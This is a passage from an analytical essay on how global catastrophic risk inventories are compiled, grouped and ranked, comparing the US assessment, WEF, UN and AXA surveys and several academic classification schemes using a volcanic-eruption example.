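In the public version, officials also combine some of the most sensitive risks into themed groups to protect national security or commercial information. Each group appears as one point on the grid of likelihood and impact, placed at the average of its risks' scores. This average can be quite misleading. Suppose a group contains one risk with a 0.1% chance of happening and another with a 30% chance. On the government's five-point scale these score 1 and 5, so the group scores 3, which for a single risk would mean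 a chance of between 1% and 5%. But the chance that at least one of the two happens is about 30%. Similarly, if a group contains a catastrophic scenario and a minor one, its average impact score is moderate.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. But the government could withhold the details and still publish the highest score in each group, which would be more useful to a local planner than the average.

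### Six threats chosen by Congress

Congress named five of the six threats in the American assessment, such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes, directly in the 2022 Act. For the sixth, it used a broader phrase, "emerging technologies". Willis and colleagues narrowed this to AI and synthetic biology, then covered synthetic biology under pandemics, which left AI with a chapter of its own. Nanotechnology would also fit the phrase but has no chapter.

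Congress offered the six threats as examples and asked for a comprehensive list, but the researchers reviewed only literature on those six. They found it through structured keyword searches of scientific databases. Such a search can turn up new evidence about volcanoes without revealing a danger that Congress overlooked. The researchers also used only unclassified and non-sensitive material, which probably matters more for nuclear war and engineered diseases than for asteroids.

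Severe solar storms are an example of what the fixed list leaves out. They could damage power grids and satellites over a wide area, and Willis and colleagues use them in their methods chapter to illustrate the options for managing a risk. But solar storms are not one of the six risks, so no chapter assesses how likely or how harmful they would be. The researchers seem aware of the general problem, because they urge governments to keep identifying new risks as well as monitoring the known ones.

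A statute also has advantages. It can make officials study something that no minister would otherwise have time for, such as a supervolcano, and it prevents them from quietly dropping a subject that becomes politically awkward. But what lawmakers know when they write it can shape the work long afterwards. Emerging technology is the part of the list most likely to go out of date, so Congress was wise to use a broad phrase there. The researchers gave up some of that flexibility when they narrowed the phrase to two technologies to keep the task manageable.

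### An editor's choice

The Global Challenges Foundation can change its list of risks at any time. In 2020 the list had eight: nuclear warfare, biological and chemical warfare, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five. The report merges the two kinds of warfare into a single entry on weapons of mass destruction, narrows AI to its role in military decision-making, and keeps climate change, ecological collapse and asteroids. Pandemics and supervolcanoes no longer have chapters.

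Strikingly, the foundation dropped pandemics, which Congress, the UN, the British government, and Stauffer and colleagues all include. In its foreword, the foundation calls the five risks on its list today's most threatening global catastrophic risks, but it doesn't explain why pandemics are no longer among them.

One possible reason is the foundation's programme of work. Four of the five risks fit its work on climate and sustainability or common security, and the heads of those two areas wrote the conclusion to the 2026 report with the head of programmes. Space may also have played a part, since each risk gets a two-page overview and a longer article by a specialist, and a shorter list leaves room for more depth. The foundation's stated purpose is to stimulate open debate about how to deal with these risks, which it can do without covering every danger. But calling these five the most threatening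 needs an argument for why the others are less so.

One clear benefit of editorial choice is speed. An editor who learns of a new danger can commission a chapter for the next edition without waiting for a statute or a panel of officials. Whether this happens depends on what a few people happen to find interesting.

### Why surveys keep the same list

Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey rate the severity of the 33 risks over two and ten years, and can nominate any risk they consider missing. This is better than a closed list, but nominated risks are still at a disadvantage. Someone has to think of them unprompted, and other respondents cannot rate them because they never see them. Respondents also cannot choose a nominated risk as the one most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, because that question allows only the 33.

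The nominations could still be useful as suggestions for the next edition. In its account of the method, the Forum does not explain what happens to them, and for the 2026 report it made only one change to the list, renaming a cyber entry. Publishing the nominated risks with a count beside each one would take little work. Readers could then see if, for example, 50 people had independently named the same missing danger, which they cannot learn from average scores.

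The Forum changes its list so little because it wants to keep results comparable from year to year. Even a small addition can alter the ranking. If the Forum adds two risks that respondents consider more severe than the one ranked tenth the year before, that risk falls to twelfth even though nobody has become less worried about it.

The UN faces the same choice. According to *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a news item from the sustainable development institute IISD, the UN Secretary-General promised a second report partly to track changes in perception. The 2026 survey again covered 28 risks in the same five groups, which allowed the UN to measure how opinion had shifted. Xinhua reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon risks would materialise, more than any other risk. Pandemics and biorisks lost the most perceived importance.

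These comparisons are probably the most valuable part of a repeated survey, and they would be impossible if officials wrote a new list each time. But reusing the list meant that respondents in the spring of 2026 were judging much the same dangers that the UN had chosen by February 2024 from older reports by other people.

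## How risks are grouped

Inventories usually sort their risks into groups. The grouping affects which dangers readers compare, which specialists a government consults, and sometimes whether a type of risk appears to be growing. Classifying the same event under each of the main schemes makes their differences easier to see.

A large volcanic eruption in the tropics could send enough sulphur high into the atmosphere to form a haze that dims sunlight around the world for two or three years. Summers would turn cold, harvests would fail in several major grain-producing regions, and countries that import much of their food would run short. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia had similar effects, and crops failed in Europe and North America the following summer. In a severe modern case, hunger would probably kill far more people than lava and ash.

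### Sorting by subject

Most institutions group risks by subject. The World Economic Forum uses five categories: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. The UN uses nearly the same five, with "political" instead of "geopolitical". It took them from STEEP, a planning checklist named after the initials of its subjects. The UN's 28 risks are spread fairly evenly, with between four (technology) and seven (politics) in each category.

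Subject headings help readers navigate a long list and help compilers notice if they have neglected a whole area of life. In its latest survey, the Forum also asked respondents how calm or stormy they expected the next two and ten years to be under each of its five headings. More than 900 people answered, and their answers depend partly on what each of them thinks a "technological" or "societal" risk includes.

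Both institutions treat a volcanic eruption as an environmental risk. The Forum puts it under non-weather-related natural disasters, which it separated from extreme weather in 2023, while the UN groups eruptions with earthquakes and dangerous weather. The UN's grouping suits this eruption better because most of the harm would come from cold summers.

A reader would not find the famine under either heading. The UN's first survey had no entry for hunger or a global food shortage. The closest entries were supply chain collapse, listed under economics, and shortages of natural resources such as land, water and oil, listed under the environment. Someone worried about the eruption would therefore have to divide that concern among several entries. Both institutions ask separately about links between risks, but their headings don't show those links.

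The UN's headings also separate dangers that overlap. The UN classes biorisks, including the deliberate release of disease, as societal risks and weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, as political ones.

The nine themes of the UK's 2023 register are less uniform. Bathgate's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* lists them as terrorism, cyber risks, state threats, diplomatic and geographic risks, accidents, natural hazards, health (of people, animals and plants), problems within society, and conflict. The state threats theme is defined by the attacker, the cyber theme by the method, and the health theme by the victim. A hostile government's attack on a hospital's computers could arguably fit all three. The mixture is untidy, but it probably suits a government whose police, diplomats and health officials each need to find the risks they handle.

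The British themes change too. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) put human diseases under natural hazards, but by 2023 health had its own theme. The 2026 edition has a new section on interference in democracy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The UK government groups its list of chronic risks into seven themes that are closer to the Forum's, although biosecurity has its own.

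An eruption might fall under more than one entry in a British risk inventory. A risk matrix from Staffordshire Prepared (2026), which covers one English county, has separate entries for a volcanic eruption, a humanitarian crisis overseas caused by a natural hazard, and disaster response in the UK's Overseas Territories. An eruption on Montserrat, a British territory with an active volcano, could involve all three. Separate entries are useful if different teams deal with ash, foreign aid and evacuation. But none of the three titles would prompt a planner to consider how an eruption might affect bread prices in Stafford two years later.

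### How misinformation became a technological risk

The World Economic Forum classed misinformation and disinformation as a societal risk until 2023, when it moved them to the technological group. It gave no reason for the move in its account of the survey's methods. The UN puts them under politics.

All three labels are defensible. People now spread false claims through social media and can produce them with AI, which supports the technological label. But rumours are much older than computers, and whether people believe them depends a good deal on how much they trust one another and their government.

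Moving misinformation from the societal group to the technological one affects comparisons of the groups over time. In the Forum's next report, misinformation ranked first for severity over the next two years, which made the top risk technological. Under the old headings it would have counted as societal, leaving one fewer technological risk near the top.

Moving a risk from one group to another can change both groups' averages even if every rating stays the same. Suppose a survey has four technological risks with an average severity of 4.0 out of 7. If the organisers add a risk from the societal group that scores 5.5, the technological average rises to 4.3. The societal average falls if its remaining risks average less than 5.5. In its actual revision, the Forum also moved disruptions to critical infrastructure out of the technological group, which makes the group's results before and after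 2023 even harder to compare.

Concern about technology may still have grown, and respondents may well have become more worried about misinformation for good reasons. Following individual entries from year to year, or recalculating the older results with the new headings, would measure the change more reliably.

Headings can also affect the main message of a single edition. The World Economic Forum reported that geopolitical and geoeconomic risks dominated the outlook for 2026, because 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation as the most likely cause of a global crisis and 14% chose armed conflict between states. The Forum classes geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade, finance and similar tools as weapons, as a geopolitical risk. An editor could reasonably have classed it as economic, which would have moved more than half of that combined 32% out of the geopolitical category.

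### Natural, accidental or deliberate

Inventories also commonly group risks by whether they come from nature, an accident or someone who intends harm. The UK government's report on its national resilience plan (2026) uses only two groups, malicious threats and non-malicious risks, and the second includes both accidents and natural hazards.

Intent matters to planners because an attacker can adapt. If the police guard one railway station, a terrorist may choose another, whereas defences do not change where a volcano erupts. Governments can also deter or arrest attackers.

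*Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, found that natural threats from outside human society are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The data on these threats are better than the data on dangers that people create, which are much more uncertain. According to the review, it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly wipe out humanity, but their likelihood and consequences strongly justify efforts to prevent them.

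This scheme classes the eruption as natural, which encourages planners to look to geological records and monitoring. But the death toll would also depend heavily on how much food people had stored and whether they shared it, so the label can make a famine seem more inevitable than it is.

Sorting by origin also separates the eruption from nuclear war, which people would start deliberately or by accident, even though smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in much the same way. Diplomats trying to prevent a war and scientists watching volcanoes have little reason to work together, but the people responsible for feeding survivors would face a similar problem in both cases.

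### What fails and how the damage spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) groups scenarios by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. It defines a critical system as one that, if disturbed beyond a certain point, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the workings of human cells to ecosystems and the food supply.

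The question about spread matters because most failures, such as a poor harvest in one region, stay local. Avin and colleagues identify three ways harm can reach most of humanity: global natural processes, such as winds and ocean currents; human networks, such as air travel and the internet; and things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. These routes can combine, as when an infected passenger boards a plane.

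The failures of prevention range from one person's poor judgement to weak institutions and political conflicts that obstruct international cooperation. The table applies the scheme to four scenarios.

| Scenario | Critical system | How harm spreads | A possible failure of prevention or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large volcanic eruption | Food supply | Haze in the upper atmosphere | Nobody prepared other sources of food |
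| Asteroid impact | Food supply | Dust in the atmosphere | Nobody could deflect the asteroid |
| Nuclear war | Food supply | Smoke in the atmosphere | Governments could not settle a conflict |
| Pandemic | The human body | Infection, helped by air travel | A laboratory had too few staff to work safely |

The first three rows differ in origin but threaten the same system. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of producing food with little sunlight may deserve more attention than someone studying each danger alone would give them. They do not call these methods a priority for that reason alone, since planners must also consider probability, cost and whether the methods would work.

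The scheme also helps a government decide whom to consult. For the eruption, the government would need volcanologists, but also specialists in the atmosphere, crops and trade, and someone who understands why institutions fail to prepare.

However, a grid like this does not show how likely each scenario is, and it quickly becomes unwieldy. Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios by critical system and type of spread but left out failures of prevention, because including them would have split each scenario into several. For example, a pandemic that follows poor monitoring of animal diseases calls for a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

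UKHSA, the public health agency, already uses a narrower version of this idea in its official inventory. It groups risks mainly by how diseases spread, with themes such as respiratory, gastrointestinal and vector-borne infection (which includes diseases that mosquitoes carry). Diseases that spread in the same way often need similar controls, such as better ventilation for respiratory infections, so the grouping is useful even for a new disease.

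### Three stages of defence

In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg grouped risks by how a catastrophe starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it kills everyone. Each stage has a corresponding defence. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if response fails.

Extinction requires all three defences to fail, so its probability is the product of the chances that the event starts, that it then becomes global, and that a global disaster of that kind kills everyone. A supereruption has roughly a 0.7% chance of occurring in a century. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have a 50% chance of causing a global famine and that such a famine would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction would then be 0.0035% per century, or about 1 in 29,000.

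Nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, so the first number, the chance that one happens, is fixed for now. But halving either of the other two would halve the total risk. This is a good reason for food stores, agreements to keep trade open, and plans for surviving in isolated places. Prevention can do more against nuclear war, because political leaders can reduce the chance that it starts.

The scheme includes weaknesses that would kill nobody by themselves. Bad global governance, for example, could delay the response to an eruption and leave survivors with less help. The scheme's main drawback is its focus on extinction. If a famine killed a billion people but others survived, the last line of defence would still count as successful. Most governments would want a scheme that distinguished between a billion deaths and a million.

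### Vulnerability and exposure

Disaster planning usually treats risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Liu, Lauta and Maas apply this approach to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first appeared in 2018). They argue that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure.

Their vulnerability categories draw on legal ideas of responsibility. The table applies them to the eruption.

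| Type of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example for the eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | People need a steady supply of food |
| Passive | A failure to act | Governments have not invested enough in food for a volcanic winter |
| Active | Careless or badly designed action | Farmers around the world depend on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice to keep the weakness | None is obvious |

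A nuclear force that stands ready to launch on warning of an attack is an example of an intentional vulnerability. Liu and colleagues argue that military planners accept some risk of accidental war because they believe this readiness deters an enemy.

The categories help identify what could change and who might change it. For example, a government cannot remove people's need for food, but it can fund research into alternative foods. The scheme also shows how a moderate hazard could have extreme results. If grain stores were low and governments distrusted one another, an eruption well below the largest class might start a long decline. Liu and colleagues call such slow, complex collapses "boring apocalypses". They worry that a simple technical solution could give people a false sense of safety. Even perfect monitoring of volcanoes, for example, would not provide food after an eruption.

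The scheme multiplies its terms together, but they are hard to quantify. Distrust between governments, for example, has no agreed unit, and it would be difficult to measure it on the same scale as an empty grain store. The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that active and passive failures are hard to tell apart in institutions, and a government that cuts its food reserves and never restores them could be an example of both.

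Exposure adds little as a separate category for a global eruption, since almost everyone would be exposed. Liu and colleagues list supervolcanoes among the exposures that come simply from living on Earth. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) instead treat exposure as part of vulnerability. They point out that the two are hard to separate in a global disaster because air travel, for example, can spread a local outbreak to everybody.

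### Risk within the global system

Arnscheidt and colleagues focus more on how dangers develop through the connections between economies, governments and the natural world. Their scheme consists of hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when an initial shock leads to much more damage than it causes directly, and latent risk remains dormant until conditions change.

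After the eruption, amplification could begin with governments sensibly trying to protect their own countries. A government that expects a poor harvest bans grain exports, prices rise elsewhere, and other governments copy the ban. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that trade restrictions after a food price shock usually push prices up further. The bans could cause famine even in countries whose harvests were only slightly below normal.

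Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends that have probably made such a chain of events more dangerous: closer connections between countries, less diversity in systems such as farming, and greater dependence on complicated technology. All three have benefits. Trade, for example, protects people against local shortages, because a country with a bad harvest can usually import food. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a comparison with ladders leaning against a wall. Tying a hundred of them together makes each less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. An eruption that damages many harvests in the same year could cause this kind of widespread failure.

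Latent risk is the least familiar part of the scheme. Suppose governments had been cooling the planet by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and disorder from the famine made them stop. Once the particles had fallen out of the air, the warming they had masked would return quickly, just as survivors were trying to restore their farms. This connection could easily be missed if the eruption and the cooling programme were listed as separate risks.

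The scheme can obscure who is responsible. Particular governments would ban the exports and particular companies would have run down their stocks, however much the wider system encouraged them. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also accept that nobody can know the full state of such a complex system, so an analyst could keep adding connections without knowing whether the most important one was missing.

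### The dispute over lists of hazards

Arnscheidt and colleagues object more broadly to most inventories. They suggest that humanity faces a single global catastrophic risk, to which eruptions, wars and fragile food supplies all contribute. In their view, listing separate "risks" confuses hazards with risk and leaves out much of what determines how bad a catastrophe would be. They offer this as a useful rule of thumb.

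Liu and colleagues raise the related concern that a government could defend against every hazard on a list and still be fragile, because the same weaknesses would leave it open to some other shock. In their example, preventing nuclear war and defeating a pandemic would achieve little if society collapsed from internal conflict a few decades later.

Planners can reply that they need named risks, each with someone responsible for it. A minister can ask one department for a volcanic eruption plan and check a year later whether the plan exists. It is hard to see who would be told to reduce global interconnectedness, or how anyone would judge whether they had succeeded. Naming risks also helps with practical preparation, since the equipment and skills for monitoring volcanoes are of little use against a virus.

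Arnscheidt and colleagues partly accept this argument. They list the lack of identifiable risk owners as an obstacle to reducing systemic dangers, and suggest that governments set up central risk offices to own them. This would help, but such an office would not control farms, ports or hospitals, so it would need the authority to make other departments act.

Research on resilience gives some support to both sides. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including large eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war. It finds that several advantages recur, such as geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems. That favours looking beyond individual hazards. But the review finds no place resilient to all seven, and many of the advantages conflict. For instance, a remote island may keep out an infection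 but then struggle to get medicines or spare parts once trade stops. Planners therefore still need to know which catastrophe they are preparing for, and the review recommends more national risk assessments.

The list and systems approaches also overlap, because an entry in a list can describe the failure of a system instead of the hazard that causes it. The UK government does this in its guide to the 2026 register, which highlights six risks for planners. Four are threats, including major flooding and a terrorist incident. The other two, water supply interruptions and power outages, are losses of a service that could have many causes.

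Compilers could treat food in the same way. An entry for simultaneous harvest failures in several regions would apply after a large eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, and the department for food could be responsible for it. The existing entry for eruptions would remain useful, because someone would still have to monitor volcanoes. Weaknesses such as public distrust of government would be harder to include, because they affect the response to almost every risk and no department has an obvious reason to take charge of them.

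## How expert surveys rank risks

The World Economic Forum, the United Nations and AXA give respondents different tasks in their perception surveys, so the rankings could differ even if all the respondents held the same views.

### The three designs

The World Economic Forum ranks 33 risks for the year ahead by how many respondents pick each as the most likely to cause a global crisis. It ranks them for the next two and ten years by the average of respondents' severity ratings, which run from 1 to 7.

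Only the question about the year ahead is clearly about likelihood. The severity question is about the "likely impact" of each risk, which people can read in two ways. Someone who thinks a nuclear attack would be terrible but is very unlikely might give it a 7 for the harm it would do, or a 3 after allowing for its low probability.

Fewer people answered the later questions. All 1,302 respondents picked a risk for the year ahead, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk, and 934 answered the question about links between risks. The Forum rejects any response that took less than two minutes. Completing all the severity ratings requires 66 scores, so a person who gave them all in just over two minutes would have spent less than two seconds on each.

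The annex to the *UN Global Risk Report* describes the first survey, which ran from February to May 2024. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of each risk on scales from 1 to 7 and said when they expected serious effects to begin. In a separate question, they ranked the five risks that most needed action from multilateral institutions, with five points for the first choice and one for the fifth.

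The UN then gave each person five risks at random and asked how well those institutions could identify each risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage. The readiness score is the average of the three answers. Because each person judged only five of the 28 risks, at most about 200 people on average rated readiness for each one. The 2026 survey again covered likelihood, severity, timing and readiness.

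The main UN ranking is by importance, which the United Nations describes as a compound of likelihood and severity without printing a formula. The published scores for 2024 run from 23.4 to 37.2. An average of two seven-point ratings cannot exceed 7, and their sum cannot exceed 14, so the UN almost certainly multiplied them:

importance = likelihood × severity

The highest possible score is then 49. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, equivalent to ratings of about 6.1 on both scales.

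This resembles the usual way of calculating an average loss, as in the earlier flood example, but the scales understate large differences. One event can be thousands of times more likely than another, yet its likelihood score can be at most seven times as high. The same applies to severity. A rare catastrophe rated 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity scores 14, the same as a common nuisance rated 7 for likelihood and 2 for severity. Multiplying the ratings is a reasonable way to combine opinions, but it does not estimate how much harm to expect.

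AXA and Ipsos ran their survey between 14 May and 24 June 2026. According to *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), in the French magazine L'ADN, each participant ranked five of the 20 risks by potential impact. A risk that everybody considered the sixth most serious would therefore not appear in any participant's ranking. In 2025, AXA had asked people to rank ten risks.

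### One set of opinions, three rankings

An invented example shows how much the scoring method can matter. Ten people rate the severity of three risks from 1 to 7, and they fall into three groups, with the members of each group agreeing among themselves.

| Group | Number of people | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Green | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

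Suppose that when these people have to pick one risk, they pick the one they rated most severe, and that when they have to rank two, they give two points to the most severe and one to the next.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | B (6.0) | C (4.6) | A (4.0) |
| Single choice | A (5 picks) | C (3 picks) | B (2 picks) |
| Points for the top two | B (12 points) | A (10 points) | C (8 points) |

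The same opinions put the risks in opposite orders depending on whether the survey takes an average or asks each person for a single choice. Risk A comes first as a single choice because half the group fears it most, but it ranks low on the average because the other half is barely worried about it. Everyone takes Risk B seriously, but few people put it first. Asking each person to rank two risks gives a third order.

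These methods suit different purposes. A government that wants to know what could cause a public panic might reasonably look at single choices, while one that needs broad support for a long programme might prefer the average. A newspaper can mislead readers if it reports that experts' "top risk" has changed without saying which question the experts answered.

The World Economic Forum's results for 2026 show similar differences. Armed conflict between states came second when respondents picked one risk for the year ahead, but fifth by average severity over two years. Pollution came 24th in the single choice, with about 1% of picks, but ninth by severity. Pollution looks a lot like Risk B, since many people rate it as fairly serious but hardly anyone expects it to set off a world crisis within months. The two questions also cover different periods, so the scoring method probably explains only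 part of the gaps.

### How the link maps work

The Forum and the UN both publish maps that show which risks respondents think lead to others. The Forum gives each person ten risks at random and asks them to choose up to five other risks that each one would be likely to trigger. It draws a line between two risks only if at least 25% of respondents identified the link. If random selection spreads the risks evenly, about 280 people judge each one, so roughly 70 must name the same consequence for the link to appear on the map.

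The UN's first survey assigned each respondent five risks at random. For each one, respondents named the risk most likely to cause it, the risk that would most worsen its effects, and the risk most likely to follow from it. The size of each point on the UN's map reflects how connected respondents believed that risk to be.

The maps differ on which risk is most connected to the others. In the World Economic Forum's survey, it was inequality for the second year running, followed by an economic downturn. In the UN's survey, it was geopolitical tensions in 2024. Tensions were still among the most connected risks in 2026, and the strongest link ran from them to large-scale war.

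Part of this difference may come from the lists. UN respondents in 2024 mostly saw the strongest links between risks in the same category, and the UN list has more political risks than any other kind. It includes war, weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of the rule of law and several other risks closely related to geopolitical tensions, so respondents had many obvious links to choose from. If the compilers had merged some of these entries, geopolitical tensions would probably have looked less central.

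A map that requires no minimum level of agreement also tends to include almost every possible link. According to allAfrica, the 2026 survey identified 705 connections. The 28 risks allow 756 links, counting each direction separately, so respondents named about 93% of them. The Forum's 25% rule solves this problem, but it favours links that are already familiar. If only a specialist knows of an unexpected way one failure could cause another, that link will usually be left out.

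The maps can still help a planner see why people are worried. The UN's respondents in 2026 thought that resource shortages, economic fragmentation, disinformation and weaker international institutions all increase geopolitical tensions, which make war more likely. This account is plausible, and a government could examine each step. But the survey shows only that many respondents believe it, and confirming it would take much more evidence.

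### Close scores and long falls

Rankings make small and large differences look the same. In the UN's 2024 results, only 1.5 points separated the nine risks ranked 11th to 19th for importance, from biological risks (32.3) to the concentration of power through technology (30.8). At the bottom of the table, 2.9 points separated 27th and 28th place.

| Rank in 2024 | Risk | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
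| 4 | Natural hazards | 35.0 |
| 10 | Large-scale war | 32.6 |
| 11 | Biological risks | 32.3 |
| 12 | New pandemic | 32.1 |
| 13 | Collapse of the rule of law | 32.0 |
| 19 | Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 |
| 27 | Collapse of multilateral institutions | 26.3 |
| 28 | Space-based events | 23.4 |

On these figures, biological risks could have fallen eight places if respondents had lowered their ratings by about 0.13 on average on each seven-point scale. War would have needed a larger change of about 0.2 on each scale to climb six places, from tenth to fourth. A reader who saw only the ranks would think that the ratings for biological risks had changed more.

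Some of the gaps are also too small to show with confidence which risk respondents considered more important. The average scores for a new pandemic and the collapse of the rule of law differed by only 0.1 points. If individual importance scores had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 10 points, chance alone could move an average from 1,111 respondents by about 0.6 points in either direction.

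The same problem affects the Forum's question asking respondents to pick a single risk. Twelve of the 33 risks, including infectious diseases, each received 1% of the picks after rounding, which means that between 7 and 19 people chose each one. If a few dozen people had answered differently, these twelve could have appeared in almost any order.

It helps to publish the scores beside the ranks, as the UN did in 2024. The Forum used its scores well in its 2026 report, noting that respondents rated every environmental risk as less severe than before over the two-year period. Lower scores are stronger evidence of a change in opinion than a lower rank would be.

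### Who answers

The UN's 2024 sample was large but unrepresentative. Europe and Northern America accounted for 46% of respondents. Only 15% came from the two regions that cover central, southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia, where more than half of the world's people live. Risk experts and civil society organisations made up about three quarters of the sample, and fewer than one in ten respondents came from business.

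These differences matter because opinions vary by region. Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, ranked a new pandemic higher in 2024 than those elsewhere did. Unless the UN weighted the answers by population, a worry shared by most people in Asia would have had less influence on the global ranking than one common in Europe.

The UN also asked some people to judge institutions they work for or represent. Its 2024 sample included 86 respondents from the UN system and 83 officials speaking for member states. They know more than most people about how these institutions perform in a crisis, but they may be reluctant to rate their own institutions poorly, or may have reasons to ask for more money.

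AXA's expert panel has a more obvious bias. L'ADN reports that 89% of the experts work for AXA and the rest come from its professional networks. Colleagues tend to read the same internal briefings and deal with the same kinds of insurance claims. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what people at one large insurer worry about, but weaker evidence of what experts in general think.

The AXA results also vary by age and country. People aged 55 and over ranked geopolitical instability fourth, while those under 35, who were more worried about health, ranked it 11th. European experts ranked geopolitical instability first. In Morocco, the public ranked pandemics and infectious diseases first, according to the article *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*. Pandemics do not appear in the global experts' top ten.

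Only 129 Moroccan experts took part, so even if they had been a random sample, their percentages could be off by almost nine points either way. In the Mexican results of AXA's *Future Risks Survey 2025* (2025), Ipsos highlights subgroups whose answers differ from the overall figure at the 95% confidence level. This test can screen out some differences that arise by chance in small samples, but it cannot correct for recruiting most of the experts from one company.

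The World Economic Forum draws its respondents from its own network, which is broader than AXA's but still consists of people the Forum knows. The results can change depending on which members take part. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Global Risks Report*, the previous year's survey had just over 900 experts, so the latest one had about 400 more. The additional respondents may have had much the same opinions as the others, but we can't tell from an average.

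### What changed between the UN's two surveys

The most striking change in the UN's 2026 results was the rise of war. It climbed 16 places to fifth for expected timing and six places to fourth for importance, according to *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. About 36% of respondents expected war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years.

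Xinhua reports that in the ranking by expected timing, a global financial crisis and a collapse of supply chains each rose 12 places, while biodiversity decline fell 17 and large-scale pollution fell 10. In the ranking by importance, new pandemics and biological risks each fell eight places, to 20th and 19th respectively.

Failure to act on climate change ranked first for importance, but major war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the UN's measures: importance, timing, connections with other risks and lack of readiness. Headlines simplified these results, with allAfrica reporting that the world feared major war more than any other risk.

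Shifts like these may have happened because the dangers changed, the news changed, or the UN asked different people.

A different mix of respondents could move a risk a few places. Suppose respondents in sub-Saharan Africa gave pandemics an average importance of 36, everyone else gave them an average of 31, and they made up 20% of the sample. The overall score would be 32. If their share fell to 10%, the score would drop to 31.5 even if every rating stayed the same. In the middle of the 2024 table, where scores are close together, that drop would move pandemics down two or three places.

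Pandemics and biological risks fell out of the top ten in every region, including sub-Saharan Africa. War and geopolitical tensions reached the top ten in all seven regions and the top five in six, whereas two years earlier they had been in the top five in only one. A change in the balance of respondents between regions could not produce such a consistent pattern, although the UN may have reached different kinds of people within each region.

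A change in the question may have affected the timing results. In 2024, respondents could say that a risk was already occurring or would have a serious effect in one to seven years. The 2026 results include a figure for the next 12 months, so the UN may have added that option. Respondents may be more willing to choose "within a year" than to say that a world-scale war has already begun.

A real increase in the danger of war is plausible. Wars were already under way in Ukraine and the Middle East when the UN ran its first survey, so respondents in 2026 presumably thought such conflicts had become more likely to spread, or new ones more likely to start. They were not necessarily right, but diplomats and officials had access to relevant information.

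The fall in concern about pandemics is harder to explain as a response to a smaller danger. The fading of COVID-19 from public debate did not make a new virus less likely to emerge, and the UK government still puts a pandemic in its highest category of impact. The United Nations itself links the fall to the passage of time, noting that attention has shifted six years after COVID-19.

In 2024, war already ranked one place above biological risks and two above a new pandemic, so its rise did not push them down the list. Either other risks must have overtaken them or respondents scored them lower. The UN found that the perceived importance of these two risks fell more than that of any other, which suggests lower scores.

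The UN could separate some of these explanations by surveying a few hundred of the same people again in its next round. If their answers changed, a change in the sample could not be the reason. It would still be difficult to tell whether they were responding to new evidence or to the news, but the free-text explanations that the Forum collects with its single-choice question might help.

### Infectious disease and the record of the surveys

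COVID-19 is the best-known test of whether the surveys gave useful warning. The World Economic Forum collected opinions for its 2020 report in the autumn of 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood.

Tenth out of 30 is fairly high for impact, so the ranking was not a complete failure. Respondents who gave a pandemic a low likelihood may have been reasonable but unlucky, since one may well be unlikely in any given year even if it is almost certain eventually. A single event is too little evidence to tell whether their estimate was reasonable.

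Infectious disease has ranked high in the Forum's reports during or soon after major outbreaks and lower in other years. In the 2015 report, which followed the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the spread of infectious diseases ranked second for impact. It had dropped to tenth by the 2020 report, then ranked first in the 2021 report, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the latest survey, about 1% of respondents picked it for the year ahead, and it was not in the top ten for severity over either two or ten years. The chance of a serious new disease probably did not change so sharply. A planner who followed the rankings would have spent less in the years before an outbreak, when there was time to prepare, than after it had begun.

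AXA's survey has a similar history. Climate change ranked first every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2020, when pandemics did. Trends-Tendances' *Le réchauffement climatique, principale inquiétude des experts et des citoyens* reports that by 2023 experts had no health risk in their top four, while the public still ranked a new epidemic second. Experts' concern about health risks fell sooner, perhaps because they regularly deal with other problems.

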